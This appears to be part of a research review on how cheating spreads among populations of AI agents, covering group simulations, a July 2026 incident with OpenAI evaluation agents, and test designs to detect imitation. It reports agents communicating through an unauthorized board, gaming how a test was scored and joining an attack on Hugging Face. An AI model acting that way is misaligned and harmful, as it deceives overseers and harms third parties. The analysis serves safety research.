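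| Contributing to a shared fund | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Preventing a shared loss | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Harvesting a resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Selfish instructions took over in the larger groups partly because of the games' rules. Each unit paid into the shared fund becomes two units, which everyone splits equally. A contributor therefore loses half of each unit it pays in when the group has four members, and about 97% of it when the group has 64. Cooperative users are also more likely to meet only one another in small groups. If half the users are cooperative, about one in 16 groups of four will consist entirely of cooperative users, but a group of 64 almost never will.

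Adding agents is therefore most dangerous where an individual gives up more by holding back in a larger group. The agents also had no way to communicate or build a reputation, and users cared only about payoffs. Changing any of these conditions could change the result, as could a rule that limits how much each agent takes.

### The OpenAI evaluation incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, intending to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

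The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, so they could pass without doing the tasks as instructed. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets were impossible to exploit in the required way, although the agents were not told this. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that their actions were outside the task, but this rarely stopped them. Some also wanted to help the other agents, and a few risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

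Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part in it. This figure may overstate how rapidly agents imitate each other, because these agents were not a random sample. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents probably found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. For the same reason, the tens of thousands of agents that never used the board are a poor comparison group.

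About 95% of the agents ran the same internal research model, so their decisions to join are much weaker evidence than 700 independent choices would be. According to one researcher METR interviewed, OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in some settings. This may have made them more willing to accept one another's requests. METR's investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, so some motives may be misclassified. The incident still shows that such behaviour can involve hundreds of agents outside a planned experiment.

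### Imitation, selection and tests that invite misconduct

If misconduct spreads by imitation, the danger depends mainly on what agents can see, but a larger population is also more likely to contain the first cheat. If each agent has a 0.1% chance of cheating without an example, the chance that at least one does is about 1% among ten agents and 63% among 1,000. A small population may therefore look safe for a long time, while a large one with a shared record is likely to have a first cheat whose example could reach every agent. Vaid's controlled experiments support this explanation well for coding teams, but they leave open how often misconduct spreads this way in normal use.

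Competition can instead select for misconduct without agents seeing one another's work. If owners keep the agents with the best scores, and cheating raises scores, cheaters will become more common each time owners replace agents. A larger population gives owners more agents to choose from, so they are more likely to find and copy one that cheats successfully. Willis and colleagues' simulation shows how this could happen, but its users choose by payoff alone. Hu and colleagues add some evidence from language models, since agents that assigned tasks to others tended to favour the cheaters without cheating themselves. The vending emails provide no test of selection because nobody replaced an agent during the year.

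Faulty tests may partly explain why agents cheat. The impossible tasks in the OpenAI incident and the effect of Vaid's sentence about acceptance both fit this explanation. If the test were the only cause, the share of agents that cheat should stay about the same as the population grows, and fixing the test should stop most of the cheating. But a faulty test alone can't explain why agents facing the same one cheated much more often after seeing an accepted cheat. Fixing tests also wouldn't remove the problem from ordinary work, where some checks are faulty and some assignments are impossible.

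These causes can also act together. A bad test may produce the first cheat, other agents may imitate it, and owners may then choose the agents with the highest scores. An experiment could separate the causes by running groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents on the same tasks, with only some groups sharing their work. In half of the groups that share and half of those that don't, the experimenters would regularly replace the lowest-scoring agents with copies of the highest-scoring ones. Imitation should make cheating more common only where agents share their work, and selection only where experimenters replace agents. If only the test matters, neither sharing nor replacement should have much effect.

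### Why a clean solo test is not enough

Even a large test of agents working alone may miss rare cheating. If no agent cheats in 1,000 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a population of 1,000 agents would have a 95% chance of containing at least one cheater. Solo runs also cannot measure how many other agents would copy the first cheater.

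To measure how cheating spreads between agents, a tester can plant a cheat marked as accepted in the shared record and count how many agents follow it. Vaid's results suggest that owners could limit the spread by running hidden tests, and giving other agents time to object, before a system marks any work as accepted. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 82% of agents cheated if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the record had not labelled it.
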